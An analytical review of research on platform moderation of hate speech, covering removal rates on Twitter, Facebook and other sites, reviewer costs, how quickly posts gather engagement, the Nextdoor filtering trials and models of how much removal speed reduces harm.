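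The researchers found no sign that Twitter dealt with the worst hate first. Violent tweets stayed up as often as other hateful tweets, including one that called for the eradication of indigenous people, but with only 60 violent tweets, the test could have missed a difference of up to about 15 percentage points. Tweets that all three annotators called hateful were no more likely to be gone than those that only one called hateful. Hateful tweets with more early engagement were slightly less likely to be gone, though in the four country samples this pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance. Violent hateful tweets also got no less engagement than comparable tweets. This is some evidence that Twitter was not hiding them, but the engagement data covered only ten minutes, which left little time for any effect of hiding to appear.

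The audit misses anything Twitter deleted in the first ten minutes. The researchers searched the day's tweets for nine phrases such as "exterminate Muslims" and got 90 matches, five of which were actually violent hate. They take this as a sign that Twitter removed little that early. The evidence is weak, because a search of surviving tweets can't show how many Twitter had already deleted. But early deletion would have to be very common to change the overall result. For the true removal rate to reach 50%, Twitter would have had to delete 37% of all hateful tweets within ten minutes.

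Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, after the tweets were posted but before the check for removals. The old moderation team stayed for about the first month after posting, when most enforcement normally happens, and none of the hateful tweets came from accounts that the new management is known to have reinstated. The result still covers only text posted on one platform on one day. The only earlier Twitter estimate that Tonneau and colleagues cite is lower. It found that 3.6% of hateful English tweets from 2020 had been removed one month after posting.

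### Why a poor classifier can still sort a queue

Twitter could not have solved the problem by deleting everything its software flagged. Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective and up to five popular open classifiers in each of eight languages, and Perspective performed best in all of them. But no threshold gave it both high precision and high recall. They also gave GPT-5.1 a definition of hate speech and asked it to answer yes or no. It found much of the hate but wrongly flagged so many other tweets that its precision was very low.

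Perspective was much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In a batch of 100,000 tweets with 290 hateful ones, the top 3,200 would contain about 145 of them. Deleting all 3,200 would remove 3,055 tweets that broke no hate speech rule. If people reviewed the tweets before deletion, those 3,055 errors would take up reviewers' time without affecting users. Reviewers would find one hateful tweet in every 22 they read, compared with one in 345 if they read in random order. At 100 tweets an hour, finding the 145 would take 32 hours instead of about 500.

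Triage can save even more time by considering the audience. Two thirds of the hateful tweets drew no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% drew 80% of the total. The researchers therefore simulated a review queue that ranks tweets by

priority = hate score × ln(1 + early engagement)

A tweet that scores 0.9 but has no interactions gets a priority of 0. With nine interactions, the same tweet gets 2.1, while a tweet that scores 0.5 with 99 interactions gets 2.3. The logarithm stops a few viral but harmless tweets from filling the front of the queue.

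The audit did not test the newer models that did well on HateCheck, and it did not use GPT-5.1 to score tweets. A current language model might rank tweets better than Perspective did, which would make the same reviewers more productive.

### What enough reviewers would cost

Tonneau and colleagues assumed in their simulation that each moderator checks 100 tweets an hour for eight hours and that three moderators check every tweet, which works out to about 267 tweets a day per full-time moderator. They used the numbers of moderators that X reported for each language in late 2023 and assigned 31% of them to hate speech, because that was hate speech's share of human moderation decisions in 2024.

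With the staff X reported for six languages, review would prevent 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across those languages. Engagement would fall meaningfully in English, French and German, but almost not at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. This does not estimate what Twitter achieved in 2022, because the company cut its workforce before X published the figures and probably had more reviewers on the day of the tweets.

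The table shows what it would cost each year to do better. Percentages are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Goal and working method | English | German | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement, three reviewers per tweet | 1.3% | $20.7 million | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement, one reviewer working twice as fast | 0.2% | $3.4 million | 1.3% |
| Find 80% of hateful tweets, three reviewers per tweet | 8.2% | $13.6 million | 16.6% |

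The 1.3% for English is about $66 million, which would pay for roughly 1,100 positions at $20 an hour, enough to check around 0.6% of English tweets. Finding 80% of hateful tweets costs much more in English because reviewers must also look for the many that hardly anyone engages with. In German, by contrast, the second goal costs less than the first, but this may just be because each estimate is based on so few hateful tweets.

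Tonneau and colleagues compare these costs with the largest fines that regulators could impose. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover, and Germany's Network Enforcement Act, then in force, allowed up to €50 million. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in English would have cost about an eighth of the British maximum, and doing the same in German would have cost less than half of the German maximum. The cost for all eight languages would exceed the 6% maximum under the EU's Digital Services Act, though that law does not cover most of those tweets. Maximum fines also give platforms little incentive to moderate if regulators rarely impose them.

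### Whether money is the limit

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate stays online because of how platforms spend their resources, not because of technical limits. Twitter's handling of other content supports this, since more than half of scam tweets and half of adult ones were no longer online. Spam accounts are easier to recognise than hateful sentences, but allowing for signs of automation narrowed the gap in removal by only about a quarter. Thalen's *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down* describes an internal report that a Facebook employee wrote in August 2019 on limiting what the company spent on moderating hate speech.

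The simulation overstates how much engagement a real review team could prevent. It ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes, then counts that engagement as prevented, even though it would already have happened. The figures are realistic only if early engagement predicts the later audience and reviewers act almost at once. A tweet that got no engagement in its first ten minutes would never reach the front of the queue, even if a celebrity shared it the next day.

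The simulation also assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see. The audit's annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and professional reviewers make mistakes too. When journalists asked Facebook about 49 posts for ProPublica's *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, the company admitted that its reviewers had judged 22 of them wrongly. The journalists had reason to question those posts, so the usual error rate was surely lower. Having three people check each tweet would reduce such errors, and the higher cost estimates already include this. But those estimates cover only direct wages, not management, training or software.

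For English and German, the conclusion holds fairly well despite these objections. Even if the true cost were three times the estimate, moderating English would cost about 4% of revenue. But English and German would need only around 1,600 of the 21,665 positions in the plan for all eight languages, and the other six would need the rest. Perspective's average precision was 31% in French but 8% in Arabic and 2% in Turkish, so reviewers in those two languages would have to read far more harmless tweets to find the hateful ones. More spending or a better classifier could make up for that, so technology is a limit there as well as money.

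### The leaked Facebook estimates

Documents that Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook in 2021 contain an even lower estimate, by employees, that the company might be acting on only 3–5% of hate speech and 0.6% of content involving violence and incitement, according to Shacknews' *Facebook only moderates 3-5% of hateful content*. Tonneau and colleagues cite the 3–5% figure as the share of hateful content that Facebook removed. Geek News Central's *Facebook Still Has A Problem With Hate Speech* (2021), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, instead describes it as the share of views of hate speech that came from posts the AI systems removed. If so, it cannot be compared directly with Twitter's 20.4%, which counts tweets, and it may leave out posts that human reviewers removed.

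The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that Mark Zuckerberg told Congress Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found, and contrasts this with the internal estimate that it removed less than 5% of all hate speech. Both figures can be true if Facebook found only a small part of the hate speech.

Facebook (2021) denied that it had misrepresented its progress and pointed to prevalence, the share of all views that are of hate speech, which had fallen by almost half to 0.05%. That does not contradict the leaked estimate either, because the leaked figure is the share of hate speech that Facebook removes. If removals did cover only 3–5% of hate speech, though, they can hardly explain the fall in prevalence. A likelier reason is that Facebook showed hateful posts to fewer people.

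Another internal report, from August 2020, examined people who repeatedly posted hate speech in the United States and found that 99% of them were still active, according to Daily Maverick. They often joined groups of like-minded users who rarely reported them.

### Reporting posts and counting what stays up

Campaign groups use a cheaper method than a full audit. They collect posts they consider hateful, usually report them with the platform's ordinary report button, and check later which ones are still up. In 2021 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) did this with 714 antisemitic posts, and the platforms took no action on 84% of them, according to Jewish News' *Social media giants ignore reported antisemitism, digital watchdog warns*. Newsweek reported on CCDH's similar test of anti-Muslim posts in 2022.

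The World Jewish Congress instead asked Jewish community members in Europe to submit posts they had come across. By May 2026, 81.3% of the 754 posts were still online, as The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* reports. The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE) checked accounts linked to a white nationalist movement, with results given in Straight Arrow's *Which social media platforms act as 'superspreaders' of hate speech?*

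| Share removed or acted on | Facebook | Instagram | Twitter/X | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, antisemitic posts, 2021 | 10.9% | 18.8% | 10.9% | 18.5% | 21.2% |
| CCDH, anti-Muslim posts, 2022 | – | 14.1% | – | 36% | 0% |
| World Jewish Congress, antisemitic posts, 2025–26 | 13.9% | 12–15% | 12–15% | 64.4% | – |
| GPAHE, white nationalist accounts, 2026 | – | 6.5% | – | 25.6% | 10.3% |

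TikTok did best in the three later tests. In another, by the group StopAntisemitism, it acted on 48% of posts and again beat Instagram and X, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Beats Instagram and X at Removing Reported Antisemitic Content* (2026). None of these groups gave every platform the same posts, so TikTok may have led partly because its sample contained more obvious violations.

The companies have mostly responded by citing other statistics or disputing the results. Facebook answered the 2021 test with its 97% proactive rate for hate speech, which doesn't count posts that stayed up. YouTube said it had acted on some of the posts in the 2022 test and promised to review the examples in the GPAHE case. X sued CCDH over an earlier report (Fortune, 2023).

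In another test, CCDH reported 300 posts to X at the end of August 2023, and 86% were still up a week later. X complained that CCDH had not sent it the posts before publishing the results, and CCDH replied that it had sent them through the report button. Within days of the publicity, X had hidden 100 of the posts and taken other action on about 102, according to CCDH's *After Facing Public Blowback, X Continues Content Moderation Failure* (2023). X could do this without a better classifier because CCDH had already identified the posts. This fits the view that effort matters more than technology, at least for explicit hate that somebody reports. That autumn, X left up 98% of another 200 posts for at least a week after CCDH reported them, according to CCDH's *Israel-Gaza crisis* (2023).

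The result also depends heavily on whether hiding a post counts as action. X acted on 67% of the 300 posts if hiding counts in full, but on 34% if it doesn't count. The Anti-Defamation League, which ran a similar test in 2024, gave X half credit for each post it hid. Under that rule, X would score 51% in this test.

A bigger weakness is that searches for hateful posts find only those the platform has not yet removed. For *X's Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026), the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH) used X's own search to find 464 posts with phrases such as "burn the mosques". CSOH argues that posts so easy to find raise doubts about X's automatic detection. They do show that X's detection missed some very explicit posts, but a search would still find some even if X had already deleted 99 out of every 100.

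Removal rates can vary widely depending on which posts are chosen. X removed 11 of 30 anti-Muslim posts that CSOH reported in March 2026, according to CSOH's *Anti-Muslim Hate and Incitement Surges Online*. MediaNama reports that when CSOH flagged 187 posts with AI-generated images of Indian Muslims, X, Facebook and Instagram removed one in total. The Jerusalem Post reports that the removal rates CyberWell found for antisemitic posts ranged from 37% to 59% depending on the narrative. But X removed none of the posts CyberWell flagged for the Arabic insult "son of a Jew", according to JNS's *X removed none of reported posts using anti-Jewish Arabic slur*.

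Campaign groups may also define hate more broadly than platforms do. The World Jewish Congress used the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism to sort the posts it studied. Platforms removed nearly 35% of the incitement to violence but none of the 28 posts that compared Israeli policy to Nazism. Platforms may therefore have left some posts up because they disagreed with the definition, not because they failed to enforce their own rules. Such disagreement does not explain why most of the incitement to violence also stayed up.

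The overall removal rates in CCDH's 2021 test (16%) and the World Jewish Congress's test (19%) are close to the 20.4% on Twitter, but this is partly a coincidence. Unlike the Twitter audit, which started from a random sample, the two tests selected explicit posts and reported them. That should raise the removal rate, while missing the posts that platforms delete quickly should lower it.

Reporting a post may have made removal more likely on TikTok, which removed 70.6% of reported posts and 64.4% of all posts, according to *Social Media Fails to Curb Rising Antisemitism* (Vilches Arguello, 2026). With all platforms combined, the removal rates were 19.5% for posts that users had reported and 18.2% for the rest, and the World Jewish Congress concluded that reporting made almost no difference. But Facebook lowers the combined rate for reported posts, because users reported 76% of the posts there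 and it removed few posts of any kind. The kind of report may matter too. In Denmark, Meta and TikTok removed more of the antisemitic posts that the monitoring group AKVAH reported as illegal than of those it reported under the platforms' own rules, according to AKVAH's *Tech-giganternes manglende moderation af antisemitisk indhold* (2026).

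## How much of a post's audience removal prevents

A removal rate counts a post removed after five minutes the same as one removed after five months, even though the number of people who saw each can be very different. Most posts get most of their views soon after they go up, so how many views a removal prevents depends on how quickly the post was gathering them and how long the platform took to act.

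### How quickly posts gather an audience

In December 2022 Twitter began showing each tweet's view count, which let outsiders measure directly how quickly a tweet gained views. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) checked the view counts of about 22,000 tweets 99 times each during roughly their first half hour. On average, views came in fastest 72 seconds after posting. They also followed about 5,000 tweets for eleven hours and checked them again after a day. The median tweet took about 80 minutes to get half of its first day's views.

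Most tweets' view counts rose little after that day. Of the tweets that had any views by then, about two thirds saw their counts rise by no more than 10% over the next two days, and only 5.5% by more than 50%.

Facebook posts keep drawing engagement for longer. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) found that posts from US news pages drew 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) studied a wider set of Facebook pages in three languages. Those posts took a median of three hours to get half of their engagement, and 83.5% of all engagement came within 48 hours, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025).

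Posts reach their audiences quickly partly because those audiences come mostly from the author's followers, not from long chains of reposts. *Cascades* (2017) reports that 68% of the tweets people viewed in their Twitter timelines came from accounts they followed directly, and almost all the rest came from one step further away. Feeds that recommend more posts by strangers, such as TikTok's, may behave differently.

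A small share of posts also gets much of the engagement. In the Facebook data that Edelson and colleagues collected, the top 1% of posts drew 58% of engagement in English, 57% in Russian and 45% in Ukrainian. How much of the audience a platform prevents overall therefore depends heavily on how quickly it removes the most popular posts.

### Whether hateful posts spread farther

If hateful posts spread faster than others, platforms have less time to remove them than these averages suggest. Researchers usually study this through cascades, each made up of a post and all its reposts. Their results conflict, partly because some studies compare hateful posts with other posts, while others compare hateful users with other users.

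Mathew, Dutt and colleagues (2018), in *Spread of hate speech in online social media*, compared how posts by hateful and non-hateful users spread on Gab, a network that hardly moderated posts and so attracted people banned from Twitter. They began with 1,863 users who had each written at least ten posts containing terms from a list of slurs and similar words. They used records of who reposted whom to find others who were probably hateful, and ended up with 1,055 hateful users and 62,827 non-hateful ones. Posts by the hateful users spread faster at first and farther from their authors. But the average cascade of reposts, counting the author, involved only 1.27 people for hateful users and 1.22 for the others, so the typical post hardly spread in either group.

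Hateful users' posts spread quickly at first because other hateful users were the first to repost them. The method partly produces this result, because it treats people as more likely to be hateful if they repost hateful users. The comparison also covers everything the hateful users posted, including harmless posts.

In *The Virality of Hate Speech on Social Media*, Maarouf, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022) compared hateful tweets with other tweets, using a data set of 25,219 in which crowdworkers had labelled 991 hateful. The hateful tweets received 22.1 retweets on average and the others 2.7. The researchers then adjusted for features of the author and the tweet, such as follower numbers and account age. For tweets by unverified authors with no hashtag, mention, link or image, their regression coefficient implies that hateful tweets had retweet cascades about seven times as large as those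 of other tweets (the researchers give the figure as eight). The gap was larger for verified authors, who at the time were mostly public figures, and smaller for tweets with hashtags or mentions.

This is the strongest evidence that hateful posts spread farther, but the sample was not random. The researchers replaced each retweet in it with the original tweet, so a tweet with 1,000 retweets was far more likely to be included than one with none. That makes both averages too high and could distort the gap between them. Hateful cascades also lasted 310 hours on average, compared with 48 for the others. These durations run until the last retweet, which can come long after most people have seen the tweet, so the 310-hour figure doesn't measure how long platforms have to act.

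By contrast, Goel, Sahnan and colleagues (2023), in *Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion*, found no significant difference in cascade size between hateful and other posts on Twitter and Gab, and only a weak one on Reddit. Who wrote a post mattered more than whether it was hateful. Users with at least five hateful posts started 56% of Twitter cascades with more than 50 reposts, 88% of those on Gab, and over 70% of the equivalent comment threads on Reddit. On Twitter and Gab, these users' harmless posts tended to spread farther than their hateful ones.

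However, people who post often are more likely to make at least five hateful posts than people who post rarely, and they may attract larger audiences anyway. Goel and colleagues found that hatefulness had little to do with follower numbers or account age, but they do not report checking whether it was related to how often people posted.

Newer data also suggest that a post's engagement depends more on its author than on its wording. In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026) examined 2.86 million posts from TikTok, X and Truth Social during the 2024 US election. They used a language model to detect six kinds of hostile rhetoric, including dehumanisation and blaming a group for social problems. After adjusting for each author's usual engagement, they found almost no link between any of the six kinds and likes, replies, reposts or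 views. The largest difference was 0.067 standard deviations, in reposts, for posts that blamed a group.

The categories are broader than hate speech and include calls to deport "criminal illegal aliens". In a test, 30% of the posts that the model flagged did not belong in the category. Such errors make real differences look smaller, but they are unlikely to hide a sevenfold difference like the one Maarouf and colleagues found.

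Comparisons that don't control for the author can show large gaps in engagement between toxic and other posts. In *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025), toxic posts by state-run accounts drew an average of 20.6 likes, reposts and replies, compared with 3.5 for their other posts. This could mean that toxicity attracts engagement, or that accounts with large audiences post more toxic material.

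The review queue that Tonneau and colleagues simulated gave no priority to tweets without early engagement. A platform that wants to limit views of hate could instead predict a new post's audience from the author's earlier posts, and check likely hate from widely read accounts before anyone reacts to it.

### What removals prevented on Facebook

Edelson and colleagues proposed prevented dissemination, the measure defined earlier. For a group of removed posts, it is

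prevented dissemination = E / (A + E)

where A is the engagement the posts had before removal and E is the further engagement they would have received if they had stayed up. Platforms can count A, but everyone has to estimate E.

Goldstein and colleagues made such an estimate for the Facebook pages of 2,551 US news publishers and commentators. They used data from an earlier study of misinformation, in which a program recorded engagement with the pages' posts about once a day between August 2020 and January 2021. They looked for posts that later disappeared, and treated the last time the program recorded a post as the time it disappeared.

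Between 14 December and 3 January, the pages published 1.35 million posts, of which 3,843 disappeared. The program last recorded the median removed post 21 hours after publication. When last recorded, the removed posts had 3.8 million likes, comments and shares in total. Goldstein and colleagues estimate that removal prevented 21.2% of these posts' expected engagement.

To estimate how much more engagement a post would have gained if it had stayed up, the researchers averaged how much the same page's surviving posts gained at each stage after publication. If a post disappeared after 21 hours, they added up the page's average gains from that point on. They calculated separate averages for viral posts, defined as those with at least 14,600 engagements, because these keep spreading for longer.

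The researchers tested this method on 10,000 posts that had stayed up. They pretended that each had disappeared at a typical time, predicted the rest of its engagement and compared the prediction with the actual figure. Individual predictions were often wrong, but the errors mostly cancelled out, so the predicted total was within 3.2% of the real one for ordinary posts and 4.5% for viral ones.

The test shows that the method works for typical posts, but removed posts may not be typical. Suppose a page's posts usually get 800 engagements in their first 21 hours and 200 afterwards. If Facebook removes a post at 21 hours, when it already has 1,600, the method still adds only 200, so it estimates that removal prevented 11% of the post's total engagement. Had the post stayed twice as popular as usual, it would have gained another 400, and the true figure would be 20%. The estimate is too low if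 the removed posts were unusually popular for their pages, and too high if they were unusually unpopular.

The daily checks cause errors in both directions too. A post might have stayed up for up to 24 hours after the program last saw it, so removal may have prevented less than the estimate. But the program could miss posts that Facebook deleted within a day, and those removals would have prevented the most.

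Only 61 of the 3,843 removed posts were viral, but they accounted for 45% of the engagement. They stayed up for a median of 24 hours, slightly longer than the rest. In the hour before their group's median removal time, viral posts gained an average of 1,583 engagements, while ordinary posts gained 7.5. At that stage, removing one viral post an hour sooner prevents as much engagement as removing about 200 ordinary posts an hour sooner.

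Removal prevented even less when Facebook changed its rules after posts were already up. Supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and on 11 January Facebook said it would remove content containing their slogan, "Stop the Steal". Older posts then began to disappear. Of the individual posts removed between 12 and 15 January, 48% had been up for more than 30 hours, and their removal prevented only 0.60% of their expected engagement. Almost everyone who was going to react to them had already done so, though such removals may still influence what the people who posted them post later.

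Edelson and colleagues had better timing data. They followed over 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages between 17 June and 1 August 2023, checking English pages every six hours and Ukrainian and Russian pages every two. They then trained a model on how posts gain engagement and used it to predict how much engagement the removed posts would have received if they had stayed up.

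| | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 12,864 | 1,071 | 2,223 |
| Share of all posts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Removal prevented between 24% and 30% of these posts' expected engagement. That is only slightly more than in the earlier study, even though the researchers checked more often and the posts came from different years, languages and pages. Both results suggest that posts Facebook removes after publication have usually received at least 70% of their expected engagement before removal.

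Neither study measured hate speech separately. Edelson told Northeastern University that most of the removed posts in the 2023 data were various kinds of spam. The earlier data set did not include the images and videos from removed posts, so Goldstein and colleagues could not reliably say what those posts had contained. Facebook might remove hate speech faster than spam because it is more harmful, or more slowly because it is harder to recognise.

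Both studies also count a post as removed if it disappears, but the page's owner may have deleted it. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children told Goldstein and colleagues that it deletes its posts about missing children once the children are found. Those posts stayed up for an average of 7.3 days, compared with 2.7 for all removed posts. The researchers see this difference as a sign that Facebook removed most of the other posts. The jump in late removals just after Facebook's announcement is probably better evidence of Facebook's role, at least for that week.

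The biggest limitation is that both studies cover only posts that people could see, so the 21% applies to removals after publication, not to moderation as a whole. Goldstein and colleagues cite Facebook's claim that it deletes up to 90% of violating content before anyone is likely to have seen it. If the figure were 90%, and the deleted posts would have had the same average audience as the rest, Facebook would have prevented 92% of expected engagement with violating posts (the whole 90%, plus 21% of the remaining 10%). The claim comes from the company and covers nudity and violence as well as hate speech.

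### What faster removal would save

Simple arithmetic shows how much speed matters. This is an illustration and not the method of either Facebook study. Suppose a post's engagement falls off exponentially, so that it loses the same percentage of its pace every hour, and that 90% of the total comes within 30 hours. The share still to come after t hours is then

R(t) = 0.1^(t/30)

Removal after 21 hours prevents 0.1^0.7, or 20%, of the engagement. Removal after four hours prevents 74%, and after one hour 93%.

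The result for 21 hours is close to the 21.2% that Goldstein and colleagues estimated, but the results for faster removal are probably too optimistic. Under this formula, a post takes nine hours to get half of its engagement, while the median in the data of Edelson and colleagues was three. A formula that puts more of the engagement at the start is

R(t) = h / (h + t)

where h is the number of hours in which a post gets half of its engagement. With h set to three, 91% of the engagement comes within 30 hours, so this curve roughly matches both Facebook studies. Setting h to 80 minutes gives a rough equivalent for views on Twitter.

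| Removal after | Exponential decline | Half within 3 hours | Half within 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 95% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 75% | 57% |
| 4 hours | 74% | 43% | 25% |
| 21 hours | 20% | 13% | 6% |

Some evidence supports each shape. In *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020), new views of social media posts declined roughly exponentially over several days. Pfeffer and colleagues tracked tweets minute by minute and found a much steeper drop at the start. A post may follow both patterns, with a rush of views in the first hours and a steadier decline afterwards.

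How quickly a platform has to remove a post depends heavily on the choice of curve. To prevent 80% of the post's engagement, the platform would have to remove it within about three hours under the exponential curve, within 45 minutes if half of the engagement came in the first three hours, and within 20 minutes if half came in the first 80 minutes. A review team might be able to remove a post within three hours, but a 20-minute limit leaves little time for the post to wait in a queue.

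A platform's average removal delay is also a poor guide to how much engagement it prevents. Under the exponential curve, removing two equally popular posts after 21 hours each prevents 20% of their engagement. Removing one after an hour and the other after 41 hours prevents 48%, with the same average delay. Goldstein and colleagues therefore want Facebook to report how many people saw a post before its removal and how much of its potential audience did not, as well as how long it stayed up.

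Platforms can also gain time by slowing down the feed. Edelson describes the problem as a mismatch between a "fast feed algorithm and slow content moderation". If Facebook showed new posts more gradually, so that half of the engagement took six hours instead of three, removal after four hours would prevent 60% of engagement instead of 43%. But harmless posts, including urgent news, would spread more slowly too. Goldstein and colleagues suggest a narrower version, in which software identifies the few posts likely to go viral and people review them before many users see them.

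Faster removal helps only with posts the platform finds. At most 20.4% of the hateful tweets in the Twitter audit were gone after five months. If removal had prevented 21% of the engagement with those tweets, as it did on Facebook, Twitter would have prevented about 4% of all engagement with hateful tweets, assuming the removed tweets were as popular as the rest. Removing the same tweets instantly would have raised that to 20%, and removing four times as many at the old speed would have raised it to 17%. These figures combine two platforms and different kinds of content, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a platform in Twitter's position would need to both find more hate and remove it sooner.

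### Two randomized trials on Nextdoor

All these estimates depend on guessing what would have happened without removal. A randomized trial can measure this, because users in a control group continue to see the posts. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two such trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. In each trial, Nextdoor hid offensive content from half of the users, without deleting it or telling the people who had posted it.

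In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a user reported it as hurtful or harmful and a model predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Users could choose to see hidden comments, but very few did. The filter reduced views of offensive comments by 12%.

In the trial that began in November 2023, Perspective scored posts and comments for toxicity almost immediately after users wrote them. Without waiting for reports, Nextdoor hid anything that scored at least 0.70 from the main feed and stopped sending notifications about those posts. Views of offensive posts were 95% lower than in the control group, and views of offensive comments, which users could again choose to display, were 70% lower.

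| | 2022 trial | 2023 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden content | Comments | Posts and comments |
| When Nextdoor hid it | After a user report and a model's check | Almost as soon as a user wrote it |
| What counted as offensive | At least one user report | Perspective score of at least 0.70 |
| Fall in views | 12% (comments) | 95% (posts), 70% (comments) |

These trials are the most direct evidence that timing matters, because they counted views instead of likes and shares, and random assignment made the two groups comparable. Grüning and Katsaros attribute the weak result in 2022 mainly to the delay before users reported comments, during which people kept reading them.

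Timing doesn't explain all of the difference between 12% and 95%, because the researchers also counted offensive content differently in the two years. In 2022 they counted every reported comment as offensive, including those that the model did not rate as bad enough to hide, which Nextdoor would have left visible even if the reports had come at once. In 2023 they counted posts as offensive if Perspective scored them at 0.70 or above, which was also the rule for hiding them. The 95% therefore measures how completely Nextdoor hid what Perspective flagged, and leaves out offensive posts that Perspective missed. If Perspective had missed half of all offensive posts, and people viewed those as often as the others, the filter would have prevented only about 48% of views of offensive posts.

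The trials also tested whether reducing the amount of offensive content people see changes their behavior. Neither trial significantly changed how often people visited Nextdoor, how much they read, how much they posted or how much offensive content they wrote. The only other significant effect was that the comments people viewed in the 2023 trial became slightly less toxic on average. This is good news for a company worried about losing users, because hiding nearly all the posts its software classified as toxic did not significantly reduce activity.

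Grüning and Katsaros think that filtering has no effect on behaviour because users do not know about it. A simpler explanation is that even an almost perfect filter barely changed the feed, since only about one in 1,700 post views in the control group of the 2023 trial was of an offensive post. The researchers also found no change in behaviour among people who had seen offensive content before the trial, but this group was small.

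The trials provide weaker evidence about how much offensive content people write than their size suggests, because so few people wrote any. The researchers calculate that they could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. For offensive comments in the 2023 trial, that is about half the average number each person wrote, so the trial could have missed a one-third drop.

Both trials covered offensive content in general, so they do not show how much filtering would reduce the spread of hate speech. Nextdoor's users also join with real names and addresses and mostly talk to neighbors. Hateful posts on X can reach strangers who share the author's views, and those readers may be more willing to look for posts the platform has hidden.

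## What models say about removal speed

The Nextdoor trials tested only two ways of timing the filter. With a mathematical model, researchers can test any delay and estimate how many further posts a removed post would have prompted. Two such models seem to give opposite results. In one, removal after 24 hours is still worthwhile, but in the other, removal loses much of its effect once delays exceed a day. The first uses tweets from two political discussions and the second covers illegal posts of all kinds, so neither is a model of hate speech alone.

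### Posts that prompt other posts

*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) models a discussion as a self-exciting process, in which each post temporarily makes further posts more likely. One harmful post prompts others, which prompt more in turn.

The measure of potential harm, n, is the average number of harmful posts that one harmful post directly prompts. It is like the reproduction number of a disease, the number of people that one patient infects. If n is 0.75, the first post prompts 0.75 others on average, those prompt another 0.56, and so on. The total, including the first post, is 1 / (1 − 0.75), or four. The half-life is the time a post takes to prompt half of its direct reactions.

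If the platform removes a post after t seconds, the post prompts nothing more. The share of its direct reactions that were still to come is

s = (30 / (30 + t))^θ

The 30 seconds represent the time before people start reacting, and θ (theta) sets how quickly interest fades. The post has by then prompted a = n(1 − s) others, which Schneider and Rizoiu call the actual harm. They assume that the platform also removes each of those posts after the same delay, so the total falls from 1 / (1 − n) to 1 / (1 − a). The harm reduction is therefore

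harm reduction = (n − a) / (1 − a)

Schneider and Rizoiu estimated n and the half-life from tweets posted in the second half of 2022. They used 479,051 tweets with the hashtag #climatescam and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst. For #climatescam, the median n was 0.75 and the median half-life was 7.48 minutes, which makes θ about 0.25. If posts are removed after 24 hours, s is (30 / (86,400 + 30))^0.25, or 13.6%. The actual harm is then 0.75 × 0.864, or 0.648, and the harm reduction is 0.102 / 0.352, or 29%, which lowers the number of harmful posts from four to 2.84.

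The reduction is larger than 13.6% because a post that never appears can't prompt others. This compounding grows with n, which is why Schneider and Rizoiu find that late removal helps most with the most harmful content. The table keeps the half-life at 7.48 minutes and changes only n.

| Potential harm (n) | Harmful posts without removal | With removal after 24 hours | Harm reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
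| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.28 | 4% |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.76 | 12% |
| 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.84 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 10.00 | 4.49 | 55% |

The #americafirst tweets had a median n of 0.44. Interest in them faded more slowly, with 19% of direct reactions still to come after a day, but removing them at that point reduced harm by only 13%. To reduce harm by 20%, the platform would have to remove them within 2.2 hours. For #climatescam tweets, the formula gives a limit of about a week.

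The percentages can mislead because late removal also leaves the most harm where n is highest. When n is 0.90, 4.49 harmful posts still appear, which is more than the model predicts for #climatescam with no removal.

Schneider and Rizoiu suggest that people who report posts should concentrate on content with an n above 0.8. That would be hard to do early enough, because they estimated n from whole discussions over a period of time, not from single new posts. A platform also couldn't just target the worse topic, because the most viral content appeared in both.

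### How much depends on the assumptions

The University of Technology Sydney's *Government regulation can effectively curb social media dangers* (2023) presents the study as showing that moderation within 24 hours is likely to limit harm effectively. The reductions of 29% and 13% are more modest than that suggests, and they depend on some generous assumptions. The next table applies the same formula to the #climatescam example, changing one assumption at a time.

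| Assumption | Harm reduction after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Original model | 29% |
| The platform removes only the first post | 10% |
| Only half of the posts that a harmful post prompts are harmful | 8% |
| The platform finds one in five harmful posts | 8% |
| Posts prompt nothing after three days | 7% |

In the original model, the platform finds every harmful post, but in the audit by Tonneau and colleagues, Twitter removed at most about one in five. Schneider and Rizoiu also fitted n to all tweets in each topic, assuming that harmful and harmless ones spread alike. If some reactions to a harmful post are harmless, or argue against it, the true n for harmful posts is lower.

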